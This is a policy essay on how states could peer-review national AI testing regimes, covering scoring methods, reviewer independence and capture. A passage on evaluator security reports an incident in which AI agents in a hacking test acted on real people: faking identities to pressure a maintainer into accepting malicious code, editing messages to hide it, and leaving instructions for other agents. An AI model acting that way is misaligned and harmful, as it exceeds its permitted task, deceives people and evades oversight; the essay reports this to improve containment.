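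Whether anybody fixes the problems a review finds depends partly on who receives the findings. Britain's AISI could not act on a recommendation that it compel developers to hand over their models, since only Parliament could give it that power. A review is more worthwhile if a minister with the power to act has asked for it and agreed to answer each recommendation in public by a set date.

The follow-up visit needs a date before the first visit begins, and the gap between them should be short. The American testing framework went from a presidential order to a finished document in about two months, so reviewers who came back after four years might find a different system. A year seems a sensible upper limit, and reviewers should return sooner if the rules change or a serious incident happens.

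Publishing a review is harder when so much of the evidence is secret, but the reviewed state could still publish the main findings and its replies, removing only the technical details. If it refuses, the states that rely on its tests should at least receive the full findings in private. If only the reviewed government reads the report, any change would depend entirely on that government's goodwill, as it did with the advice to Japan.

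Any penalty would probably come from other states rather than from banks. The most natural one is for those states to stop accepting the reviewed regime's test results and run their own tests. Developers would then face delays and repeated work, and might press their home government to fix the problem. This would influence a government whose developers want to sell abroad quickly, but would have very little effect on one that does not care whether anyone else accepts its results.

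A review can take little of the visitors' time. The main mission to Japan took ten outside experts less than a week. The national evaluator would carry more of the burden, because the people who can explain its tests to visitors also run them. For a small institute, preparing for a review could mean testing one model fewer that year. It should accept that if the reviewers will see real cases and somebody with authority has promised to act on what they find. If its government only wants a certificate to show its allies, the staff would do more good by testing the model.

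## Setting the standard: what reviewers should measure

Without an agreed standard, reviewers may judge a foreign regime by how closely it resembles their own. The older review programmes avoid this by breaking a regime into questions and turning the answers into ratings. How they combine the answers matters because a total score can hide a single weakness that makes the rest of the regime useless.

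### Aviation's single score

ICAO, the UN's aviation body, audits national regulators against eight "critical elements". Five are things a state sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with money and staff, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance. The other three are things it does: licensing companies and people, inspecting them afterwards, and resolving the safety problems it finds.

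Auditors work through a list of "protocol questions", of which there were 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains that each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight areas, such as airworthiness or accident investigation. The answer is either satisfactory or not, and if the auditors can't get enough evidence, it is not. Questions that don't apply to a country drop out, so a state that builds no aircraft loses nothing by having no rules for building them. The score, which ICAO calls "effective implementation", is

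score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100.

A state that satisfies 520 of 650 applicable questions would score 80 per cent. This method is useful because a government can see exactly which answers lowered its score, and because ICAO raises the score only after checking evidence that the government has fixed the problem.

But every question counts equally, including the bad ones. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* says a group of experts reviewed the list and found that some questions had nothing to do with safety oversight, so a state's score partly reflected its other abilities.

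The average also obscures where states are weak. At the end of 2024, the mean score across 159 states was 68.7 per cent. States scored highest on having an aviation law, at 78.3 per cent, and lowest on resolving safety problems, at 57.1 per cent. West and Central Africa scored 82.6 per cent on legislation, close to the 84.5 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region, but only 35.7 per cent on resolving problems, about half the other region's score. Between 2014 and 2024, scores for the five elements that a state sets up rose by an average of 9.6 points worldwide, but the score for resolving safety problems rose by only 2.

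ICAO has responded by calculating two partial scores alongside the total. One covers only the three elements that concern implementation. The other covers "priority" questions, which are those with a large effect on flight safety. A state with a low priority score is supposed to fix the failures urgently.

Small differences in these scores probably mean little. ICAO compared repeat audits over ten years and found that 50 had higher scores than the previous audit, by about 21 points on average, and 39 had lower scores, by about 15. ICAO takes the overall gain of 5 points as a sign that the programme works. That may be right, but swings this large in both directions could also come from changes in the questions or disagreement between auditors.

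### Two ratings for money laundering

FATF, the body behind the grey list, rates each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. Technical compliance means that the required laws, powers and procedures exist on paper. Assessors rate the country on each of FATF's 40 Recommendations as non-compliant, partially compliant, largely compliant or compliant. Effectiveness means that the system achieves its purpose. Assessors rate the country on each of 11 "immediate outcomes" that a working system should produce, as low, moderate, substantial or high. Assessors do not infer effectiveness from the laws, so the country has to demonstrate results.

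Results on the two sets differed widely. FATF (2022) reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the 40 Recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012. Yet of the 120 countries assessed, 97 per cent had low or moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in private business. Only 10 per cent supervised businesses effectively. Although 52 per cent had adequate laws to reveal who really owns a company, only 9 per cent were getting substantial results from them.

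The comparison is a little unfair to the countries because FATF updated the technical ratings from later follow-up reports where it could, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original assessments. Those go back as far as 2013, and some countries may have improved since. Old data alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 52 and 9 per cent, though, and FATF complained that many countries took a "tick box" approach to passing laws. It decided to give results more weight in its next round of assessments and to concentrate on the largest risks, so that a country could not do well by winning easy convictions in areas that mattered less.

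An AI review should copy the double rating, because a single mark would be misleading for both the British and American regimes. Britain would rate poorly on paper, because AISI has no legal power over developers, but better in practice, because developers have usually let it test their models. The United States would rate well on results, because it took models off the market in June 2026, but poorly on paper, because it has no published criteria. A single mark might rate both regimes as "moderate" for opposite reasons, and readers wouldn't know what either government needed to fix.

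### What the existing AI guidance covers

Two sets of guidance offer a starting point for deciding what reviewers should measure. One is NIST AI 800-2, a draft released in January 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent of the American testing centre. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and mainly for the technical staff who run the tests.

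*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network of national institutes (now abbreviated as NAAIMES), builds on that draft and goes into more detail on drawing out a model's abilities. It covers only tests that a computer can mark, mostly of what a model knows or can work out. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results.

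Neither NIST nor NAAIMES wrote its guidance to judge a government. An evaluator could fully follow both documents in a country where nobody has the power to delay a dangerous release. A standard for national regimes can take much of its content on testing from them. Aviation's critical elements are the best source for the rest because they cover law, staffing, inspection and repair. Together, these sources suggest eight criteria.

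### Legal power, independence and access

The first criterion is whether the national evaluator has the legal power to demand what it needs and the independence to report findings that its own government or a developer would rather not hear. ICAO requires a state's aviation law to give inspectors access to aircraft, facilities, staff and records. It also expects states to fund the regulator adequately, give its staff guidance on conflicts of interest, and offer pay and conditions that keep qualified people. All of this carries over easily to AI, where a developer can offer a good tester several times a civil servant's salary.

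Much of the evidence is public, since it consists of statutes, budgets and rules on moving between government and industry. Access agreements with developers are harder to review because they may contain trade secrets, but reviewers could read the clauses on publication and termination without seeing the technical annexes. They should also ask to see one case in which the evaluator reached an unwelcome conclusion, and compare the first draft of its report with the last. If no such case exists after several years of testing, it would be worth discussing why.

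Reviewers should next check whether evaluators had timely access to the right model version. An evaluator may have tested a model thoroughly but received it two days before release, or may have tested an early version that differed from the public one. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact test code and all the settings. The serving company matters because nominally the same model can have materially different abilities at two providers, for instance if one compresses it to save money. NAAIMES suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

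For this criterion, reviewers need to know when the evaluator got access to each model, when testing ended, when the public got the model, and what the developer changed in between. A developer's unreleased plans are a trade secret, so reviewers should choose models already on the market. The dates then reveal little, and the reviewers can still work out whether the testers had enough time. An average would also mislead them, because a regime that had three weeks with each of nine minor models and one day with the most dangerous one has an average of 19 days.

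### Whether the tests are any good

A model's score depends on how hard testers try to bring out its full abilities, so the third criterion is this effort, which specialists call capability elicitation. Testers rewrite the instructions, give the model more time to reason, or switch off its safeguards, and see whether it does better. If they stop too early, a dangerous model can look harmless. A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

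Testers can also err in the opposite direction, by adjusting the instructions until the model does well on a particular set of questions. The result may then reflect those questions more than the model. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the questions into three groups. With 100 questions, testers might look closely at 3 to see how the model behaves, use 72 to improve their methods, and save 25 for the final score. Nobody should look at those 25 until the methods are final.

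Reviewers can ask for the record of what the testers tried, what they discarded and how the score changed. If the score was still rising when testing stopped, the testers probably had not found the model's limit. This record is among the most sensitive material an evaluator holds, because it contains working methods for defeating safeguards and, in some fields, dangerous answers. But reviewers could still learn a good deal from a graph of scores against hours of effort, with the methods removed.

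Results also have to be repeatable, meaning that another competent team, given the same model and instructions, would get the same answer within the first team's stated margin of error. Evaluators therefore need to keep full logs, run each question several times and report the uncertainty. When they use one AI model to mark another's answers, NAAIMES wants them to check a sample of the marks against human judgement.

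Margins of error in this field can be wide. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 hacking tasks, or 40 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.07,

which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 26 to 54 per cent. If the government starts to worry at 50 per cent, the evaluator cannot rule out that the model is over the line. Running the same 50 tasks a hundred times would pin down how well the model does on those tasks, but it would not show how the model does on others like them. NIST makes this distinction in a companion document, AI 800-3, which also tries out a statistical method on 22 models and finds that it often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Reviewers should find out which of the two kinds of uncertainty an evaluator reports, since a government usually needs to know about the second.

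To check repeatability, reviewers could pick a few tests for the evaluator's own staff to rerun, seeing only the scores, not the questions. They could not expect the scores to match exactly, because language models give varying answers even when testers turn off the deliberate randomness.

The fifth criterion is coverage of risks. Regimes differ greatly here, since the American benchmarks deal only with hacking and the Chinese rules mostly with content. A review standard should require each state to explain how it covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, whether through its own testing or another state's, but it should not require every state to run every test. The evidence is a table that lists a test for each serious risk and the date it was last run. An evaluator should also be able to list what it does not test. That list is sensitive because it would show a hostile reader where the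 gaps are, so reviewers could read it on the evaluator's premises and report only whether the gaps are serious.

The international guidance is thin on several of these risks. NAAIMES leaves out studies of "uplift", which measure how much a model helps a person do something compared with, say, an internet search. This may be the most important measurement for biological weapons, because a model's exam score does not show whether a novice could act on its advice. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI is short for superintelligence, announced a first draft about such studies, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. A review standard written this year would need to leave room for that draft, and probably for many other documents.

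### From a finding to a decision

A sixth criterion is whether the regime has a rule that links test findings to decisions, and somebody with the power to carry those decisions out. AISI reports that the French institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to settle first which decision a test will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. The advice is also good for well-funded institutes, because a test that could not change what the government does may still be interesting science but adds nothing to the regime.

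Officials should write down and date their decision rule before they see a model's scores. If they decide what counts as dangerous afterward, they can always set the threshold just above the score of the model they want to approve. NAAIMES describes a safeguard called preregistration, in which a team writes down its experiments, and even drafts the report, before it receives the model. A government could do the same by committing in advance, for example, to ask for stronger safeguards if a model solves more than half of a set of tasks, and to delay the release if the developer refuses.

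Reviewers should then take two or three real cases and follow each from the test report to the minister, to see who received the finding, when, what that person decided and whether the developer complied. A finding that nobody answered counts against the regime, but an overruled one does not necessarily, because ministers may have good reasons to accept a risk. The files may contain intelligence about attackers or a developer's confidential replies, but reviewers can usually do without either. A redacted file with the dates, the names of the offices and the decision would give them most of what they need.

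### The evaluator's own security

An evaluator that tests dangerous models can cause harm by accident. Until the summer of 2026 this risk was mostly theoretical, and a review standard written before then might well have left it out.

In late July AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The developers' filters against hacking were off, and the agents had open internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 runs and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

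In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

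AISI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, because its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases it had only narrowly avoided harm and had depended on people being vigilant.

Anyone writing a standard can learn from the causes. AISI had accepted open internet access when models were weaker and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Nobody was watching the runs live. The agents had no instruction to leave real people alone. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, though agents also misbehaved in runs that were set up properly. That mistake also affects test quality, because a model that fails a task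 it wrongly thinks impossible may score below its true ability.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to disconnect the internet unless a test needs it, but the purpose is to stop models from looking up the answers. AISI believed its test needed the internet, so it could have followed this advice exactly and still had the same incident. The seventh criterion should therefore address more directly what a model could do to people outside the test and what would stop it. The evidence would include the network controls, live monitoring and a record of who approved each exception. Reviewers could also ask for a drill in which a harmless program tries to reach a forbidden address, and time how long the staff take to notice. These details are sensitive because they would help an intruder steal the unreleased models and secret tests on an evaluator's computers, but reviewers can watch a drill without receiving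 a map of the network.

Open incident reporting belongs under the same criterion. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It told GitHub, the site that hosted the software project, and contacted others who were affected. It also began checking its older tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and said it intended to have METR, an independent research group, review the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. Other evaluators using the same setup could learn from these disclosures before they had a similar incident.

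Reviewers should ask how the evaluator found each incident, how long that took, whom it told and what it changed. If they only counted incidents, AISI would do worse than an institute that had the same accident and never noticed. An evaluator that reports no incidents should have to show that it looked for them.

### Follow-up after release

The last criterion is whether anyone in the regime still checks a model in the months after its public release. Developers update their models, users find new ways around the safeguards, and outside tools can make an old model more capable.

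The right model for this element is aviation's weakest one, under which ICAO expects states to resolve safety problems on time, track progress and use enforcement if necessary. For AI, the evidence would be a register of every serious finding, with the dates when the evaluator told the developer, the flaw was repaired and a second test confirmed the repair. Reviewers could learn a lot just from how long findings have been open. If a third of the serious ones are still open after a year, the regime has a problem, whatever the findings are. Descriptions of unrepaired flaws should stay redacted. To check that the register is genuine, reviewers can pick a few closed entries and ask to see the second test.

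### Why 90 per cent can be a failing mark

Suppose a review team turns these criteria into 50 questions, and two regimes each satisfy 45 of them. Both score 90 per cent on ICAO's formula, even though all five of Regime A's failures concern the power to act on findings, while Regime B's are scattered.

| Criterion | Questions | Regime A meets | Regime B meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power and independence | 6 | 6 | 6 |
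| Timely access to the right version | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Bringing out full abilities | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Repeatable results | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Coverage of risks | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Findings linked to decisions | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Security and containment | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Follow-up after release | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 45 | 45 |

Regime B has a few minor problems to fix. Regime A has excellent testers who can identify a dangerous model but can only warn people about it. Those warnings have some value, because a developer may listen and other governments may act. But it would be a serious mistake to take "90 per cent" as a sign that Regime A will stop a dangerous release.

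Giving each criterion equal weight hardly helps, since Regime A then scores seven out of eight, or 87.5 per cent. Averaging lets strength at one stage of a regime offset weakness at another, but better tests cannot make up for having nobody to act on the results.

Taking the lowest criterion score fits the problem better. If *s*ᵢ is the number of questions a regime satisfies under criterion *i*, and *n*ᵢ the number that apply, the two methods are

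average = Σ*s*ᵢ ÷ Σ*n*ᵢ and minimum = the smallest *s*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ.

Regime A's minimum is 0 and Regime B's is 80 per cent, for follow-up after release. ICAO's priority score would also show part of the difference. If ten of the 50 questions were priorities, and Regime A's five failures were among them, its priority score would be 50 per cent. But this works only if somebody chose the right ten questions beforehand.

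Using the minimum gives a regime that fails one criterion completely the same zero as a regime that fails all eight, so a government gets no credit for its work on the other seven. It also makes the result more sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a regime deserves full marks, but reviewers have a 2 per cent chance of wrongly failing it on each of 50 questions, independently of the others. If the standard demands a perfect score on every criterion, the chance that this regime fails is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If it demands 80 per cent on every criterion, which in this example allows one failed question in each, the chance drops to about 5 per cent. Real mistakes would be less random, so a second reviewer should recheck any criterion that scores below the threshold.

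The most useful result would therefore be two ratings for each of the eight criteria, one for what exists on paper and one for what happens in practice. Each practice rating would have a minimum, and there would be no overall score. Reviewers would report all sixteen ratings so that a government can see its progress. States deciding whether to rely on the regime's tests would look first for any practice rating below the minimum. They might reasonably make exceptions. For example, a country that only wants a second opinion on a model's hacking ability can use Regime A's results if it has the power to act on them itself.

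Some governments will dislike a minimum, because an average makes almost every regime look good and gives governments less reason to change. A minister in Regime A who can announce a score of 90 per cent is unlikely to ask parliament for the missing power, since that would mean a fight with the developers for another ten points. With a minimum in place, the minister would have to explain why other countries won't accept the regime's approval of a model as sufficient.

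## Choosing reviewers and protecting their independence

A government that could fail a review has good reason to influence the people who give the ratings. Capture is the bending of a reviewer's or regulator's judgement towards those it is meant to judge. Governments can capture the review team, for example by filling it with friends. Developers can also capture the national regime long before the review begins, as Japan's parliamentary commission concluded TEPCO had done with the nuclear regulator. Each problem needs its own safeguards, because even an independent review team may fail to notice that a regulator has grown too close to a company.

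### How governments criticise their friends

Since 2008, United Nations members have commented on each other's human rights records in the Universal Periodic Review. A state presents a report on itself, other governments share 140 minutes to make recommendations, and the state then announces which it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions and graded each from 1, for praise or a very small request, to 3, for a demand that the state change its behaviour.

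Governments were more lenient with states they were close to. Terman and Voeten measured political closeness by how similarly two states vote in the General Assembly, and found that recommendations were 0.13 points milder for each standard deviation of closeness. Military allies were also milder, by about 0.05 points. These average effects are small, and allies did make 1,454 recommendations of the harshest grade. But reviewers can be far too polite. When Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, more than 50 of the 64 governments that spoke congratulated it on its record, less than three years before an uprising drove out its president.

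States also seem to take criticism more seriously when it comes from friends. They accepted 56 per cent of the harshest recommendations, and were 8 percentage points more likely to accept one from a government one standard deviation closer to them, even when the subject was the same. Terman and Voeten think this is because a friend has an obvious reason to keep quiet, while a state can dismiss a rival's criticism as hostility. Accepting a recommendation is easy, though, and Terman and Voeten did not measure whether anyone's rights improved.

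In an AI review, British experts would probably soften their criticism of the American regime, but the US government would be more likely to listen to them than to Chinese experts who said the same thing. The softening may be acceptable if the review is meant to persuade the reviewed state, but it makes the result less accurate for a country like Kenya that wants to know whether it can rely on an American test.

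The data did not support the common worry that governments review others leniently in the hope of lenient treatment in return. Governments due for their own review in the same year were no more lenient than others. This is only mildly reassuring, because every state is reviewed every few years. If all of them hold back for that reason, a comparison between them would not show it.

### What participants think of their own reviews

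Jongen (2018), in *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption*, surveyed officials who take part in three anti-corruption reviews: the OECD's review of foreign bribery, the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO), and the review mechanism of the UN Convention against Corruption. She received 272 responses from a sample of 558 and also interviewed 45 people.

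The officials trusted each other about equally in all three reviews, with averages between 2.84 and 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 4. Their ratings of political bias differed much more. On a scale where a higher score means less bias, GRECO averaged 2.97, the UN mechanism 2.60 and the OECD review 2.44. Officials can evidently trust their colleagues and still think that the process is biased. The OECD review was rated the most biased but has some of the best evidence of changing behaviour, so a review that officials consider biased can still be influential.

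Interviewees said the bias arises because the OECD group tends to expect each country to follow the recommendations it made to earlier ones, so delegates resist any recommendation that would later embarrass their own government. Several admitted to Jongen that they had been lenient towards neighbours or countries with similar legal systems. Others complained that the United States had too much influence because it could send large, well-prepared delegations, though some added that this helped the group put pressure on laggards. Delegates whose own countries had received an unwelcome recommendation partly offset the leniency by making sure that other countries received it too.

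*Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (Carraro, 2019) used a survey and 40 interviews to compare the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review each other, with the UN's treaty bodies, which are committees of independent experts that monitor human rights treaties. Half the respondents thought the governments' review gave a largely or completely accurate picture of a state, while a substantial majority thought the expert committees did. However, most respondents thought the governments' review exerted a good deal of public pressure, and only a little over a third thought the committees did.

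One of her interviewees suggested hiding the country names in the reports about Finland and China. This person thought a reader could tell which country respected human rights more from the experts' reports, but not from the governments' reports. Nobody seems to have tried this, but it would be an easy and rather good test for any review programme.

Both surveys measure opinions, and participants were partly rating their own work. About 77 per cent of committee members told Carraro that their recommendations were largely or completely practical, compared with 53 per cent of the diplomats who dealt with them. Expertise may also matter less for pressure than the interviews suggest. Jongen's interviewees blamed career diplomats for the lack of pressure at UN anti-corruption meetings. But when Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen compared five peer reviews, the participants' expertise did not explain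 the differences. Institutional factors and the participants' acceptance of pressure explained them better, according to the abstract in FASoS Research's *Open access article published in ‘Cooperation and Conflict’*.

### Assessors who do the job once

Reviewers can also be too inexperienced to resist a persuasive host. FATF coordinates assessments of countries' money-laundering controls, and a large proportion of assessors in the 2003 to 2012 round assessed only one country. Halliday, Levi and Reuter (2014) called this a serious problem in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money*. They had interviewed staff at FATF and the IMF (which carries out some of the assessments), examined four IMF assessments closely, and visited Germany, the Netherlands and Mauritius.

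Countries with high corruption and huge flows of illicit money received ratings on core recommendations similar to those of much cleaner countries. Political pressure could explain this, but so could the method, since assessors in that round looked almost entirely at laws and programmes rather than results. A first-time assessor has never seen another country's system from the inside and may not recognise a poor one. The review's organisers cannot learn much about the assessor either, because they have only one set of ratings from that person and nothing to compare it with.

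### Altered data at the World Bank

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Although it was not a peer review, it shows how governments can influence a rating without approaching the people who calculate it. The Bank suspended the report in 2020 because of irregularities in the data and hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

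The lawyers reported in September 2021 that China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th in the 2018 edition. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the Bank was asking its member states, including China, for more capital. According to the lawyers, the president's office and Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, pressed the staff, who reviewed China's data and changed enough of it to return the country to 78th. Staff also altered Saudi Arabia's data for the 2020 edition so that Jordan would no longer rank as the most improved country. Georgieva denied any wrongdoing, and the IMF, which she led by then, kept her on after its board found the evidence inconclusive. The Bank stopped publishing the rankings.

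The pressure on the analysts came from their own managers, who needed a member's goodwill for something else, so choosing more honest analysts would not have solved this problem. A review programme should therefore lock the review team's ratings on a known date, before the programme's managers or any government sees them. Anyone who later changes a rating should have to sign the change and give a reason, and the reviewers should see both.

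### Foreign regulators examine the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, and after the second crash it invited foreign regulators to review that certification. Their findings are the best available account of reviewers examining a regulator's dependence on a company.

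Christopher Hart, who had led the US accident investigation board, chaired the panel. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) records that the panel met three times between May and September, for four weeks in all. The FAA and Boeing briefed the panel, which spent two weeks going through certification documents that Boeing held.

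The panel could not see what Boeing had told FAA staff in earlier briefings about MCAS or establish how experienced the FAA's engineers were. It had no maintenance expert, so it made no judgement about maintenance. Still, it had far more time and a much narrower subject than the ten experts who spent six days reviewing Japan's entire nuclear regulator.

Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. It initially delegated to Boeing the approval of about 40 per cent of the plans for certifying the MAX, and it delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents about MCAS that it had first kept for itself. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

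The panel found signs of "undue pressure" on the Boeing employees who were making decisions for the FAA. These employees had to try to resolve any difficulty inside Boeing before they could involve the FAA's experts. Boeing had extended MCAS to low speeds without updating some of the certification documents, and the description of the system was scattered across several of them. The FAA's staff knew that MCAS existed but did not know enough to judge it independently. The panel believed that if the FAA's staff had been more involved, Boeing would probably have had to make the design safer.

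The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not call this capture or object to delegation itself. Much of what it described could happen to an honest regulator with too few engineers. But the effect on the regulator's judgement is similar to that of capture, and reviewers who look only for bribes or friendships would miss it. The panel also had the advantage of starting after two crashes, when it was already clear which system to examine, so its success does not prove that a routine review in 2017 would have picked out MCAS.

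### Why AI regimes are exposed to both

Few people have tested frontier models for dangerous abilities, and many of them learned how at companies whose models they later tested. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined AISI to lead its research. Paul Christiano ran a research team at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. These moves are not improper, and both institutes would have known less without such people. Moves in the other direction are harder to guard against, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to go easy on it.

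The same shortage affects the review team. A programme may have only a few dozen candidates left after it excludes the reviewed state's staff, people who still hold shares in the developers and anyone who cannot get the necessary security clearance. Most of them will know each other, and some will have run joint tests with the institute under review.

Voluntary access makes national evaluators even more dependent on developers. The FAA could legally refuse to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, yet it lost track of the plane's MCAS flight-control software. AISI cannot require developers to give it access to a model, so it has more reason than the FAA had to keep them happy.

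Reviewers of an AI regime could borrow several checks from the 737 MAX panel. They could work out how much of the evidence behind a decision came from the evaluator's own tests rather than from the developer, and whether the developer's share grew as the release date approached. They could also check whether the evaluator had enough staff assigned to each developer to question what it was told. Reviewers should also talk to junior testers without their managers present and ask whether they can report a problem without going through the developer's liaison staff.

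### Who writes the standard and who applies it

In the US scheme, the NSA director both sets the threshold and applies it. This leaves room for uncaught mistakes, which worry the Federation of American Scientists, and also for favouritism. The director could interpret the threshold loosely for a favoured company, and outsiders could not detect it because the threshold is classified.

The research centres that the Federation wants as assessors would leave the final decision to the government agencies. They cannot easily take other work and already have relationships with the agencies involved, so they are well protected from the developers' influence but much less so from the government's. The NSA sponsors one of the centres on the Federation's list, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Assessors from another country would not depend on the NSA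 but may have ties to their own country's developers.

International bodies have the same problem. FATF writes the rules on money laundering and also judges whether countries follow them. *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, published by U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, cites critics who see this as a serious lack of separation of powers, because a country has no formal way to dispute the final decision. But the people who wrote a rule usually know best what it means, and a field as small as AI testing may not have enough experts for two separate bodies.

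A reasonable compromise would be to let the same institutes supply people to write the standard and to apply it, but never let the same person do both at once. A committee would write the standard and publish it before a round of reviews began. A separate group of reviewers would apply it and send complaints about unclear wording back to the committee for the next round. A small panel, with members from neither group, could hear appeals from states that thought the reviewers had misread the standard.

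### Choosing the team

Officials from other national evaluators know the work and can persuade their own governments to act on what they learn, but their employers have diplomatic interests. Independent experts, such as academics or staff of nonprofit testing groups, seem to give a more accurate picture, if Carraro's respondents are right, but governments find them easier to ignore. An AI review could use both, with independent experts in the majority when the team agrees its ratings and officials from other states leading the follow-up. Career diplomats should not take part in the rating.

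Selection by lot prevents a state from arranging a friendly team, and it spares the organisers from explaining why they passed somebody over. It does not correct bias in the pool itself. The Universal Periodic Review draws lots for the three states that compile each report, but those states have no special role in the discussion, so the draw does little to prevent soft criticism. A pure lottery could also produce a team with five experts on hacking and nobody who understands biological weapons. Drawing one name at random for each speciality would be better.

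Reviewed states will often want a veto over the reviewers. They may have a legitimate reason, such as a reviewer's past work for a hostile intelligence service. But even a limited veto can bias the team considerably in the state's favour. Suppose that 10 people in a pool of 30 would go easy on a particular state. If the organisers draw a team of five by lot, there is about a 19 per cent chance that lenient reviewers will form a majority. If the state can first remove five of the other 20, the chance rises to 30 per cent. The state should therefore have to give a reason for each objection, and somebody else should decide whether it is good enough.

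Recusal means that a reviewer steps aside because of a conflict of interest. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a frontier AI developer would remove many of the people who understand the models best. A narrower rule could bar reviewers from rating any case that involves a company they worked for in the past two years or still hold shares in, but let them answer the team's technical questions. People who helped build the reviewed regime, or recently ran joint tests with it, should not rate it either. The 737 MAX panel did this without excluding the FAA completely.

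### Money, vetoes over the text, and dissent

Reviewers paid by the state under review may worry about being invited back, and if their own governments pay them instead, rich states will supply most of the reviewers. A common fund avoids both problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for company audits in the United States, where an opt-in industry fee would help finance auditors and a neutral body would assign them. For reviews among states, governments could pay by a fixed formula several years in advance, so that the largest contributor can't threaten to withhold its money just before its own review.

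The programme's permanent staff need protection too. According to U4, David Lewis, FATF's former top official, complained that he was "constantly" under pressure to fill posts with people from member governments instead of hiring through open competition. Seconded officials are cheap and often very good, but they will want their old ministry to take them back.

The reviewed state should be able to correct facts and protect secrets before publication, but not to block a rating. In the UN anti-corruption mechanism, reviewers and the reviewed state must agree on the text. Its participants rated its accuracy 2.68 out of 4, compared with 2.96 for the OECD review and 3.07 for GRECO, where the reviewed state has no vote. Still, several African and Asian delegates defended the UN's arrangement to Jongen because they thought states were more likely to act on a report they had helped to write, and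 that fewer would join without such control. Their argument is serious if the alternative is no review.

Even when the reviewed state cannot vote on its own report, its allies can. Under the OECD and GRECO rules, all the other members have to agree before they adopt a report, so one ally can hold out for gentler wording. Under FATF's rule, an assessor's finding stands unless all the members except the assessed country agree to overrule it, so an ally has to persuade everybody else. AI reviews should adopt FATF's rule.

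Reviewers also need a way to disagree with each other. The FAA told members of the 737 MAX panel that they could submit recommendations whether or not the others agreed, so no member had to weaken a finding to get the rest to sign. But readers can't tell whether one member or all of them supported a particular recommendation, so the reviewed state can dismiss any finding it dislikes as one person's opinion. An AI review team could avoid this by publishing the majority's rating for each criterion, along with how many members disagreed and why. It could withhold the names of those who disagreed, since their own governments might punish them for their votes.

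### Finding a lenient reviewer

If reviewers serve several times and record their ratings separately before they discuss them, a programme can check them for leniency. Suppose that four reviewers have each scored the same four regimes out of 100 on one criterion. (The figures are invented.)

| | Regime A | Regime B | Regime C | Regime D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 64 | 61 |
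| Reviewer 2 | 68 | 78 | 58 | 72 | 69 |
| Reviewer 3 | 56 | 66 | 46 | 60 | 57 |
| Reviewer 4 | 60 | 70 | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 61 | 71 | 55 | 65 | 63 |

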